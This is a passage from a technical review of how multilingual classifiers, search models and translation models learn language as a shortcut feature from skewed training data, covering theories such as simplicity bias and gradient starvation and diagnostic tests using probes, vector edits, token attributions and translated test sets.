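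The researchers also repeated the contests with probes, small linear classifiers trained on the activations of the original model with its weights frozen. Strengths predicted these results even better, with an R² of 0.85 and the correct winner in 96.5% of contests. In probes at different depths, language was fairly strong in the early layers, much weaker in the middle ones and the strongest feature near the end. The researchers suggest that the middle layers work with more abstract features. Strength is relative to other features, so the language may still be readable in the middle layers.

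### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking holds up fairly well in other models. On 100 pairs covering all the features, the researchers compared Qwen3-1.7B with two larger Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. However, all five models are generative, and the study covered only Spanish and English. The ranking could differ in an encoder such as mBERT, or for two languages that are harder to tell apart.

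For some pairs of features, a single number per feature is not enough to predict which one the model will learn. When the researchers trained a model to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned the mood. When they swapped the pairing, so that confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy, it learned the confidence. A similar reversal occurred with sycophancy and hedging. The reversals usually involved features that were correlated in the model's activations, but not all correlated features produced one, and the researchers found no conclusive explanation.

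In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on closely matched features, the model gave the same answer for almost every input and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes also changed which feature the model relied on. If a developer trains a model once and it learns the intended feature, that result may therefore be due to chance.

Because the researchers did not write much of the code themselves, they think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, though they put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. Their biggest concern is the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. Many contests and several models support the broad result that language beats most features that require understanding. A feature's exact rank and the explanation for a particular reversal deserve less confidence.

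The case is also more extreme than most real datasets, because a skewed dataset usually contains some counterexamples. In the study's experiments, either counterexamples or prompts that named the intended feature could change what the model learned.

### Why one feature wins

Researchers have proposed several theories of why a network prefers one predictive feature to another. These theories do not all measure the same thing, and according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

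One explanation is that training favours simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes using that feature. A simple feature needs one, while a complex feature, whose classes alternate along a line, needs several. In the paper's datasets, either kind of feature was enough for perfect accuracy. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the examples and left the rest alone. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference.

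They found the same with pictures that put a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks used only the digit. The networks still favored the simple feature when it was less reliable than the complex ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proved that if a single straight cut can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer relies mainly on the direction of that cut, however many complex features are also available.

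Simplicity bias broadly fits the ranking. A linear classifier can read the language from a pre-trained model's vectors, whereas recognising a lie requires knowledge of the subject. But nobody has counted how many straight pieces a decision boundary would need for features such as hedging or sycophancy inside a language model, so the theory does not predict the ranking in advance. A feature's simplicity also depends on what the learner can change. An inserted word barely changes the average activations of a passage, so it is a weak signal for a probe that uses those averages. Fine-tuned models relied on such insertions much more than their effect on the activations would suggest, possibly because a model can learn during fine-tuning to attend to the one place where they occur.

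A second theory is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. The usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p, so an example influences training less as the model gets better at predicting it. At the start, when p is 50%, the slope is 0.5. Once the language alone brings p to 99%, the slope is 0.01, which leaves only a fiftieth of the original training signal for learning from the content of the text.

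Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave this a formal definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two features of unequal strength that are coupled in training. The proof covers two labels and very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. In a small demonstration, a network trained on two interlocking groups of points separated them with a curve that used both coordinates. When they moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network ignored one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not get the network to use it.

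The theory predicts that a skewed set will affect a model very differently from one with empty cells, where some combinations of language and label never occur. On the entailment and contradiction pairs of the XNLI mix, a model that used only the language would assign the correct label a probability of 75% on three quarters of the pairs and 25% on the rest. The loss on the rest, the French contradictions and English entailments, would keep a slope of 0.75, and the model could lower it only by learning the content. The Spanish code example has no such exceptions, so once the model has learned the language, almost no training signal remains for learning about code.

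*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence from fine-tuned language models for the first step, that models learn shortcut examples faster. It used a Chinese dataset in which the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same. It called a word biased if the word occurred at least three times in the training data and at least 80% of its examples had the same label. About 41% of the training examples contained such a word. When BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa saw these examples first, the loss fell faster than when the examples were in random order, and when they saw them last, it fell more slowly. The experiment does not show that the biased words kept the models from learning anything else, and examples with biased words may also be easier for other reasons.

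Starvation explains how a small lead can let one feature dominate, but it assumes that one feature starts ahead. It doesn't obviously explain why a model should collapse to a constant answer when two features are closely matched. One would expect the model to learn both, because neither is far enough ahead to starve the other.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, come closer to explaining the lead itself. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features. One gave the right label 90% of the time, and the other was at most as reliable but was scaled up to make it more available. They then compared each network's reliance on the second feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier. Networks relied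 more on the more available feature when both were equally reliable and, with enough scaling, even when it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. A bird image classifier also relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified, and less so when the researchers removed parts of the background or its colour.

The optimal classifier in these experiments corresponds to the ideal case above, where the label table alone determines the effect of the language. Availability is a reason to expect a larger effect. If the results carry over to text, a model trained on the XNLI mix could add more than 1.1 nats for French, because recognising French is much easier than judging whether one sentence follows from another. But Hermann and colleagues tested only vectors and images, so the size of any excess in language models has to be measured.

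Availability also fits the feature-strength study better than the other two theories do. In each comparison, both features predict the training labels perfectly, so they differ mainly in availability. For probes, suppose that Spanish shifts a passage's average activations by a vector u, English by −u, code by v and prose by −v. A probe trained on Spanish code against English prose points roughly in the direction u + v. Spanish prose lies at u − v, so its score is (u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|². The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the activations more. The probes' actual strengths closely matched this prediction.

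The calculation gives the same winner if Spanish is paired with prose instead, and with probes, swapping the pairing did indeed very rarely change the winner. Such reversals occurred almost only in fine-tuning, where the activations themselves change during training, so a theory that gives each feature a fixed availability cannot explain them. Fine-tuning did respond to availability in another test, in which the researchers made losing features more intense, for instance by turning every sentence of a passage into a blatant lie. This moved the fine-tuned model towards the losing feature by 3.7 nats on average, enough to change the winner in 58% of near ties but not where one feature had won decisively.

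The probes are linear and clearly favour available features, which seems to conflict with the theory. Hermann and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that linear networks have no availability bias and that networks with a common non-linear unit, the ReLU, do. Two differences between the settings probably explain the conflict. The features in the proof are noisy, so some examples separate them, whereas the probes had no such examples. The probes' training also penalised large weights, which favours features that need only small ones.

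How available a feature is to a pre-trained language model depends largely on pre-training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that two things predict a feature's influence after fine-tuning: how easily it can be extracted from the pre-trained model, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides.

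In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) tested both factors with language itself as the feature. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, such as a person's city of birth, written in two artificial languages. They gave some facts in only one language and checked whether the models could recall them in the other. The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language where they had appeared, but between 40% and 100% in the other language, depending on the training data. The models that did badly had gone through an early phase in which their activations grouped sentences by language instead of by meaning.

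To vary how informative the language was, the researchers added the same number of new facts to a dataset in two ways. In one version, the additions made each city or year equally common in both languages. In the other, they went to the language where that city or year was already more common. Recall across languages was consistently worst in the second version. It was better in the balanced version even when no fact appeared in both languages, so the improvement did not depend on translations. The researchers attribute the early grouping to language being useful before a model has learned the facts, because knowing that a sentence is Spanish makes a Spanish city a better guess. They report that it also matters how easy the languages are to recognise, which they varied by, for example, feeding the model single characters instead of whole words.

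These models were tiny, had no pre-training and recalled facts instead of classifying texts, so the numbers do not apply to a fine-tuned encoder. The experiment does show that changing the dependence between language and answer, with the amount of data held fixed, changes how a network organises what it learns. Any multilingual encoder can easily tell French from English. A developer can do little about that before fine-tuning, but can change the label mix more easily.

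## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on language

A developer can estimate how much a classifier will rely on language from the mix of labels for each language in the training data, but the trained model can rely on it more or less than expected, so the developer has to test the model itself. The first tests need only the model's predictions. Later ones examine its internal vectors and the contribution of single tokens. In the last test, the developer translates the test texts and checks whether the predicted labels change.

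Jung and van der Plas ran most of these tests on the same set of models. They drew two training sets from XNLI and two from the Amazon reviews. For each dataset, one training set had their deliberate skew and the other had the same label mix in every language. The two sets were the same size (524,000 sentence pairs for XNLI, 719,000 reviews) and shared as many examples as possible, so the amount and quality of the data should not explain differences between the resulting models. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on each set. Below, "skewed model" and "balanced model" refer to models trained on the skewed and balanced sets.

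### Accuracy on balanced test data

The test sets contain every label equally often in every language, so guessing from the language gains nothing on them. The skewed models did worse in all four comparisons:

| | Balanced model | Skewed model | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, XNLI | 81.0% | 78.3% | 2.7 |
| mBERT, reviews | 58.0% | 55.6% | 2.4 |
| XLM-R, XNLI | 82.9% | 81.2% | 1.7 |
| XLM-R, reviews | 59.6% | 58.6% | 1.0 |

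These losses are unlikely to come from an unlucky draw of test examples. The difference between two models has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points with 6,600 XNLI pairs and about 0.4 with 30,000 reviews, so each loss is roughly 2.5 standard errors or more. But training also adds randomness, for example through the order of the examples. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with three random seeds, accuracy on another English inference set had a standard deviation of 0.35 points for BERT and 1.1 for RoBERTa. Jung and van der Plas report one number per model and no spread. XLM-R's one-point loss on reviews could be due to chance in training, though chance is a less likely explanation for losses in all four comparisons. A developer can check by repeating each training run a few times.

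A lower score can also have more than one cause. The skewed XNLI set has about 44,000 French contradictions, compared with 87,000 in the balanced one, and a model might do worse on them because it saw fewer. Accuracy for each combination of language and label is more informative than overall accuracy. A model with the shortcut should lose accuracy on French contradictions and gain some on French entailments, and when it gets a French contradiction wrong, it should tend to predict entailment.

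In real collections, some combinations of language and label may have too few examples for a balanced test set. Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025), in *M4FC*, collected fact-checked claims about images, written in ten languages. Most of the claims were false, so to balance the labels they had GPT-4o write true claims from the known facts about an image, and replaced a random half of the false claims with these. They recommend using the multilingual versions of the data only for evaluation, because of linguistic biases. A classifier may also recognise the style of generated text, which then becomes another non-task attribute.

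### Predicted labels by language

Sorting the same predictions by language shows which way the errors lean. On XNLI, as already described, the skewed mBERT leaned towards entailment in French and towards contradiction in English. On the reviews, every star rating made up 20% of the test set in each language, and mBERT's predictions were distributed like this:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
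|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Spanish, Japanese: training | 6.6% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| French, Spanish, Japanese: predicted | 13.9% | 20.6% | 20.1% | 19.6% | 25.8% |
| German, English, Chinese: training | 33.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 6.6% |
| German, English, Chinese: predicted | 27.3% | 20.7% | 16.9% | 20.4% | 14.7% |

The predictions follow the training mix at the two ends of the scale but not between them. Four-star reviews were twice as common in the French, Spanish and Japanese training data as in the group that includes German, yet the model predicted four stars slightly more often for the latter. A likely reason is that ratings are ordered. If the model gives German reviews lower ratings, five-star reviews that it rates as four stars replace the four-star reviews that it rates lower. A developer who checked only the four-star column would conclude that nothing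 was wrong. Average ratings show the difference between the groups. They were 3.67 and 2.33 stars in the training data, a gap of 1.33, and 3.23 and 2.75 in the predictions, a gap of about 0.5.

Jung and van der Plas do not give the same table for the balanced model, so it remains possible that mBERT would rate Chinese reviews lower after any training, for instance because it processes Chinese less accurately and defaults to low ratings. The same explanation would have to hold for German and English, and in the opposite direction for French, Spanish and Japanese, so the skew is much more likely to be the cause. A developer with only one or two languages would need the balanced model's table to draw the same conclusion.

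### Reading the language from the model's vectors

Jung and van der Plas froze each fine-tuned model and trained a logistic regression probe to identify a text's language from the final summary vector. They did this once with the task's texts and once with 1,000 Wikipedia articles per language, each time scoring the probe on texts it had not been trained on.

| | Balanced, task texts | Skewed, task texts | Balanced, Wikipedia | Skewed, Wikipedia |
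|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, XNLI | 61.5% | 92.8% | 61.4% | 89.9% |
| mBERT, reviews | 61.3% | 84.7% | 48.0% | 64.6% |
| XLM-R, XNLI | 55.6% | 83.8% | 58.2% | 86.5% |
| XLM-R, reviews | 30.9% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 74.4% |

Guessing would give 50% on XNLI, which has two languages, and 16.7% on the reviews, which have six, so 61.5% on XNLI is close to chance while 61.3% on the reviews is far above it. In every row, the language is easier to identify from the skewed model, but the size of the increase depends on the texts. For XLM-R trained on reviews, it is 7 points on the reviews and 36 on Wikipedia.

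These scores mean little without a comparison model, because language can be read from nearly every multilingual model. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) trained classifiers on the layers of a large multilingual model and distinguished about 200 languages with an F1 score between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. A high score is therefore normal, and only a higher score than that of a model trained the same way on balanced data suggests that the skew had an effect.

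### Why readable information may go unused

Even a clear rise does not show that the language affects the labels. This follows from how the classification head works. It multiplies the summary vector by one set of weights per label, so for sentence pairs that exist in both languages, the average difference in log-odds between the French and the English versions is

average gap = (w_ent − w_con) · (m_fr − m_en)

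where w_ent and w_con are the head's weights for entailment and contradiction, and m_fr and m_en are the average summary vectors of the two versions. If the head has several layers, the formula applies to the input of the last one. When the two differences are at right angles, the product is zero, and the language has no average effect on the choice between these labels, however far apart the French and English vectors lie. The probe's score depends on the second difference and not at all on the first. A developer who has translated test pairs can compute the whole product in a few lines of code.

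Experiments in other settings have found that some models rely on language information and others do not. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied encoders that match captions to pictures and do far worse in Swahili than in English. A simple classifier could identify a caption's language from the output vector with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then applied LEACE, a formula that removes all the information a linear classifier could use to identify the language, while changing the vectors as little as possible. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but the share of captions matched to the right picture changed by at most 1.5 points, about as much as when they removed random directions. The encoders' vectors therefore contained the language, but it did not account for the poor results.

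The opposite happened with summaries of Swiss court cases. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied the same formula to document vectors used to find a case's summary in another language. For German and Italian, the share of searches with the right summary as the top result rose by up to 65 percentage points. Shared language had evidently been making document vectors similar regardless of content. A probe would have scored well in both studies, so its score could not have distinguished them.

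A model's output can also depend on information that a probe can barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for an image model that counts objects. The model used information from the object vectors in its middle layers, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the probe could read the count from the object vectors, but changing them had no effect on the answer.

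### Editing the language inside the model

A more direct test is to change the language information inside the model and measure the effect on its output. Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023) did this in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, using mBERT and XLM-R models that had not been fine-tuned and were predicting a hidden word.

For each of four language pairs, such as English and Spanish, they trained a linear classifier to identify the language from each token's final-layer vector. They removed the part of the vectors that the classifier used and trained another classifier on the remainder, for four rounds in total. Then they added the removed parts back at three times their original size, with the signs set so that every part pointed towards the chosen language.

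Suppose the last word of "I ate a cherry" is hidden and the edit pushes its vector towards Spanish. If the model uses the language information, Spanish words should become more likely, English words less likely, and words from a third language should change little. Both mBERT and XLM-R behaved this way. Words from the new language became more likely in 98% of cases in mBERT and 92% in XLM-R, while third-language words changed much less. The Spanish word for "cherry" gained no more than random Spanish words did, so the edit changed the language of the models' predictions without translating the missing word.

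Removing all the language information that a linear classifier could detect in XLM-R took about 32 rounds, after which the model's most likely words were gibberish. Srinivasan and colleagues stopped at four rounds to keep the model working, which left some language information in place. They note that the outcome depends on the number of rounds and the strength of the push.

The same edit could test a fine-tuned classifier. A developer would push the summary vectors of French texts towards English and count how many labels change, and in which direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the main directions along which eleven languages differ in four large language models and then removed them. In the layers examined most closely, the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, but a new probe trained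 on the edited vectors identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. If a developer removes such directions and the labels stay the same, the classifier may therefore still be relying on language information that the edit missed, which the developer can detect only by retraining a probe after the edit.

A developer should also compare the language edit with an edit to other high-variance directions, because random directions are too easy a comparison and can make the language directions look special. Removing random directions left the old probe's accuracy at 100%, but in the same three models, removing the directions along which the activations vary most, chosen without any language labels, also damaged the probe badly.

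The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. Han and colleagues found no effect when they erased language from the output vectors, but a large one when they intervened three blocks before the output. Replacing the summary state of a Swahili caption there with that of its English translation raised correct matches from 22.1% to 69.1%. Using the state of an unrelated English caption made matching worse than leaving the state unedited, so the replacement had to encode the same content as well as look English.

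### Attributing predictions to tokens

Probes and edits work on whole vectors, while SHAP, the masking method that Jung and van der Plas also used, gives each token a value of its own. Together with a constant, these values add up to the predicted probability:

p(text, label) = b + Σ S(token)

Here S is a token's SHAP value, and b is the base value, the probability the model assigns to the label when every token is masked.

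They classed tokens as positive if their value in the balanced model was above 0.01, negative if it was below −0.01, and neutral otherwise. About 60% of tokens were neutral, with 20% in each of the other groups. For each group, they then added up how much the values in the skewed model differed from those in the balanced model, and averaged these sums over all texts in a language.

In mBERT trained on the skewed XNLI set, neutral French tokens raised the probability of entailment and lowered that of contradiction. Neutral English tokens did the reverse. On the reviews, neutral German, English and Chinese tokens raised the probability of one star. Adding up the values matters because nearly every token reveals the text's language. If French raises the probability of entailment by 20 points in a text of 40 tokens, each token contributes half a point on average. That is below the threshold for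 counting as positive, and a developer who looked only at the most influential tokens would miss the effect.

The smaller contribution of informative tokens in the skewed model is weaker evidence. Values differ somewhat between any two training runs, so the tokens with the highest values in one model will tend to have lower values in another, even without the skew. A second balanced model, trained with a different seed, would show how much of the decline comes from this selection effect, but that comparison is missing. Selection cannot explain the result for neutral tokens, because the French and English tokens moved in opposite directions.

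Token values are also hard to compare between models with different base values, meaning the probabilities they give a label when the text is fully masked. Suppose two models both give a review a 60% chance of five stars, but one gives a fully masked text 20% and the other 40%. The token values must add up to 40 points in the first model and 20 in the second, so every group of tokens may seem less influential in the second, although the predictions are the same. Jung and van der Plas had this problem with the five-star label, for which the skewed model had a much higher base value.

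Their solution was to retrain the models with an extra loss term, which is lowest when the model gives all labels the same probability for a fully masked text. This made the base values much more similar without hurting task performance, and the main findings held, including for XLM-R. Because this method requires retraining, it doesn't help with a finished model. For a finished model, a developer can compare languages within that model. A fully masked text has no language, so French and English texts of equal length share the same base value.

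### Translating the test texts

The most direct test from a user's point of view is a counterfactual edit, in which the developer translates each test text and checks whether the predicted label changes. Jung and van der Plas did not run this test, but their results suggest what it would find. If the French and English halves of their XNLI test set were translations of each other, at least 13% of the pairs would need to have different predicted labels to account for the difference between the two label distributions.

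When a classifier changes its label after translation, it may be responding correctly to a change in meaning, so a changed label alone doesn't prove a language shortcut. In one XNLI pair, "standing" entailed "upright", but the Chinese translator wrote "sitting upright", which turned entailment into contradiction. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024) describes a cruder mistake in an Urdu XNLI pair, where "pretty scary" became a word that only means "pretty".

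To measure how often translation changes the correct label, *XNLI* (2018) had two bilingual annotators label 100 pairs each in English and French. They chose the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. The English figure shows that most of the disagreement in French has nothing to do with translation. For Burmese, *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) reports a larger gap, with 71.25% agreement in English and 63.25% in translation. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but less conclusive. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a Gemma model gave 92.6% of machine-translated prompts the same label, harmful or harmless, as their English originals. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell how many of the label changes came from translation errors and how many from the judge's errors.

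Translation errors can also favour one label, which makes their effect look even more like a shortcut. *XNLIeu* (2024) compared machine translations into Basque with versions corrected by professionals. The most common kind of error turned entailments and contradictions into neutral pairs. A classifier that labelled each translated pair by its actual meaning would therefore predict "neutral" more often in Basque than in English.

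A model without skewed training data can still predict different labels for a text and a good translation of it. In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, Levy, John and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned mBERT to recognise positive and negative sentiment in five languages, with 4,425 positive and 2,193 negative training texts in each. They tested it on sentences that human translators had translated and other native speakers had checked. The model labelled "As a Black woman, she feels hopeless" positive in English and negative in Chinese. When they replaced "a Black" with "an Asian", it labelled the sentence negative in English and positive in Chinese. The mix of labels was the same in every training language, so it cannot explain these differences. Generative models show similar differences. According to *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual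 Consistency* (2026), a Gemma model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital of France is", but only 13% after the German equivalent.

The test therefore needs controls for the text and for the model. For the text, the developer can add versions that change the wording but not the language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which studies a different question, compares each original with a translation, a paraphrase in the same language and an unrelated sentence. It also includes Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which changes the script but not the words. If paraphrasing a French text changes the label as often as translating it into English does, the classifier is sensitive to wording and may not rely on language at all.

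A paraphrase lacks the typical flaws of a translation, so it helps to add a back-translation, from French to English and back. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) trained a model on English text translated into Spanish and back to separate the effect of phrasing from that of language. Back-translated text has been translated twice, so it probably contains more errors than text translated once. If labels still change more often between the French original and its English translation than between the original and its back-translation, translation errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

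The best control for the skewed model is a balanced model tested on the same texts. Mistranslations affect both models, so the developer should measure how much larger the gap between French and English is in the skewed model. This comparison also controls for differences like those that Levy and colleagues found.

The share of changed labels is still a crude measure, because it depends on how accurate the model is. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model that is always right is also always consistent, and proposes comparing models separately on questions they answer correctly in both languages, one or neither. In classification, it is simpler to look at the direction of the changes. Suppose the predicted labels of 120 pairs switch between entailment and contradiction when the pairs are translated. If the language had no effect, about 60 of the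 pairs should be labelled "entailment" in French, give or take 11. If 95 are, the model leans towards entailment in French. The developer can then have people check these 120 pairs for translation errors, which takes much less work than checking the whole test set.

Label counts miss shifts too small to change the label, so the developer should also average the difference in log-odds between the two versions. This average would be 2.2 nats in an ideal model trained on the XNLI mix.

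### Weighing the results

Translation and internal edits are the only tests here that change the language while trying to hold everything else fixed, so they give the best evidence that the language causes a label. Balanced accuracy measures how much the shortcut harms performance, and the table of predicted labels shows which way it skews them, but either can look suspicious for other reasons. Probes and token attributions are more useful for learning how a shortcut works than for deciding whether one exists. If a probe can easily identify the language but translated texts keep their labels, there is nothing to repair. When Jung and van der Plas retrained XLM-R on the skewed reviews with per-language class weights, it regained most of the lost accuracy, even though a probe could then identify the language of the reviews slightly more easily.

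Their evidence is strong for the direction of the effect and weaker for its size. The results for predictions, probes and neutral tokens all shifted in the direction expected from the skew, on two datasets and with two models. But they created the skew artificially, with equal totals for every language and label, whereas real collections usually have uneven totals too. The models also date from 2018 and 2019. XLM-R lost less accuracy than mBERT on both datasets, which might mean that better pre-training offers some protection, but two models with no reported spread are not enough to establish that.

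*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, is the nearest thing to a replication on a newer model. It describes two classifiers, built on the generative model Qwen3.5, that screen users' prompts for harmful requests. For an early version, the developers had translated only the harmful training prompts into other languages. The classifier then treated non-Latin script as a sign of danger and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The company gives no error rates for this version, and its training data was far more skewed than the XNLI mix, but the result shows that the fault is not limited to older encoders. Developers can run the same check in minutes with a few harmless sentences in each language, although it will only catch a shortcut strong enough to override such clearly harmless content.

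## The same fault in search and translation models

Search and translation models can also learn a language shortcut, even though they do not choose from a short list of labels. A search model may rank a poor document in the question's language above a good one in another language. A translation model may produce English when the user asked for German. Controlled experiments in both fields have linked these errors to the language combinations in a model's training data.

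### How a search model learns to match languages

Many search systems use a dual encoder, which turns the question and each document into separate vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's. Roy and colleagues distinguish two degrees of alignment between languages in such a model. Under weak alignment, the closest document to a question in each language is the most relevant one in that language. Strong alignment also requires relevant documents in every language to be closer to the question than irrelevant ones in the question's own language. A model needs strong alignment to search well in a collection that contains several languages.

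To see what produces it, they fine-tuned mBERT as a dual encoder on pairs of questions and answers. Their loss, the in-batch softmax, needs no separate collection of wrong answers, because it uses the other answers in the same batch (the group of examples that the model processes together). If S(q, a) is the similarity between a question and an answer, the loss for question i is

loss = −log [ exp S(qᵢ, aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(qᵢ, aⱼ) ]

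where the sum runs over all answers in the batch, here 64. This is the ordinary classification loss with the 64 answers as the classes.

The researchers started from 80,000 English pairs and used machine translation to build versions in 11 languages. The last two columns of the table follow from how they combined the languages:

| Training set | Pairs | Batches | Right answers in the question's language | Wrong answers in the question's language |
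|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-En | 80,000 | English only | 100% | 100% |
| X-X | 880,000 | 11 languages mixed | 100% | 9% |
| X-X-mono | the same 880,000 | one language per batch | 100% | 100% |
| X-Y | 9,680,000 | 11 languages mixed | 9% | 9% |

In X-X, the right answer is always in the question's language, and most wrong answers are not. A model that gives each of the 64 candidates the same probability has a loss of ln 64, or about 4.2 nats. If the model instead divides its probability equally among only the candidates in the question's language, the loss falls to about 1.9. This is because an average of 63/11, or about 5.7, wrong answers share that language, which leaves 6.7 candidates and a loss of ln 6.7. (Averaging the loss over random batches gives 1.84.) Matching languages can therefore remove more than half of the loss without using the question's meaning.

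The non-task attribute here is whether two texts share a language, and the formula for the ideal constant also applies to it. In X-X, a match is 11 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, which adds ln 11, or 2.4 nats, in favour of a candidate. The constant for a mismatch is minus infinity, because no right answer in X-X is in another language. In X-X-mono and X-Y, a match is equally common among right and wrong answers, so it carries no information.

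In X-X, though, the model cannot pick the right answer by language alone, because about six wrong answers per question are in the same language as the question. It can rule those out only by their content. One would therefore expect X-X to produce a model that searches well within each language but badly across languages.

### What the batches changed

The test, XQuAD-R, has 1,190 questions in each of the 11 languages and a pool of about 13,000 candidate sentences. Every question has 11 right answers, one per language. The score is mean average precision, which is the share of right results up to and including each right answer in the ranking, averaged over the 11 answers and then over all questions. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that ranked the answer in the question's language first and the other ten near the bottom would score about 0.1.

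| Training set | Mixed pool | Pool in the question's language only | Mixed pool without one random other answer | Mixed pool without the same-language answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-En | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| X-X | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| X-X-mono | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| X-Y | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The comparison between X-X and X-X-mono is the most informative, because the two models had the same training pairs and differed only in how the researchers grouped them into batches. Using one language per batch more than doubled the score on the mixed pool. The model trained on mixed batches did worse than the one trained on English alone, despite having eleven times as much data.

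The last two columns test for the bias more directly. If a model had no preference for the question's language, removing the answer in that language would lower its score no more than removing any other answer. The X-X model loses about a third of its score, while the X-Y model loses almost nothing. The English-only model also shows a clear preference, although its fine-tuning didn't reward one, so some of the bias probably comes from mBERT's pre-training.

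A linear model's accuracy at telling English from Chinese texts by their vectors followed the same order. It was 99.2% after X-X training, 97.7% after En-En, 87.5% after X-X-mono and 54.0%, close to chance, after X-Y.

A developer who tested each language separately would have missed all this. In single-language pools, X-X scores within 0.01 of the best model. Because the model never has to choose between languages in such a pool, the test hides the fault, just as a held-out set with the same skew as the training data does.

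X-Y, by contrast, scored best on the mixed pool and worst on single-language pools. Roy and colleagues describe the weaker single-language scores as a drawback of strong alignment and leave open whether better training could avoid it. Less practice may partly explain these scores, because all the models trained for 100,000 steps but only one in eleven X-Y pairs had a question and answer in the same language. X-Y's advantage over one-language batches is also less certain than it appears on XQuAD-R, because the two tied at 0.49 on a second test with fewer languages and fewer right answers per question. Translating everything into English at test time beat every multilingual model on both tests.

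Developers still use one-language batches, partly because wrong answers in other languages are too easy to rule out, so a model learns little from them. In *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Mo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a recent embedding model (one that turns texts into vectors for search) with batches that kept to one language but varied the topic. Without the one-language rule, its ranking score fell from 70.6 to 69.4 out of 100. Each test pool contained a single language, so the score measures search quality, not bias. Wrong answers in other languages are also too easy for models that recognise authors by their style, and *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) likewise recommends batches that mostly keep to one language.

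### A loss that compares rankings

One-language batches remove the reward for matching languages, but they don't train the model to compare documents across languages. In *Language Bias in Information Retrieval*, Yang, Jiang and Baldwin (2025) add a loss term, LaKDA, that does. It assumes that a query and its translation should produce the same document ranking.

For each training query, the method picks a translation in another language at random. The model scores one shared set of documents for both versions, and a softmax turns each list of scores into probabilities, p for the original and p′ for the translation. The extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

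D = Σ p′(document) × log [ p′(document) / p(document) ]

It is zero only when the two lists are identical. Yang and colleagues gave this term and the usual search loss equal weight.

Their data come from the European Parliament, whose members speak in 24 languages. The queries are debate titles, which have official versions in all 24, and the documents relevant to each title are the speeches from that debate. In the table, search quality is 100 divided by the rank of the first relevant speech, averaged over queries. Agreement is the rank correlation between the top five results for different language versions of a query, on a scale from −100 to 100.

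| Training loss | mBERT, quality | mBERT, agreement | XLM-R, quality | XLM-R, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loss only | 35.6 | 13.1 | 46.5 | 11.7 |
| With query vectors pulled together | 24.0 | 13.8 | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| With LaKDA | 40.0 | 16.5 | 61.0 | 15.9 |

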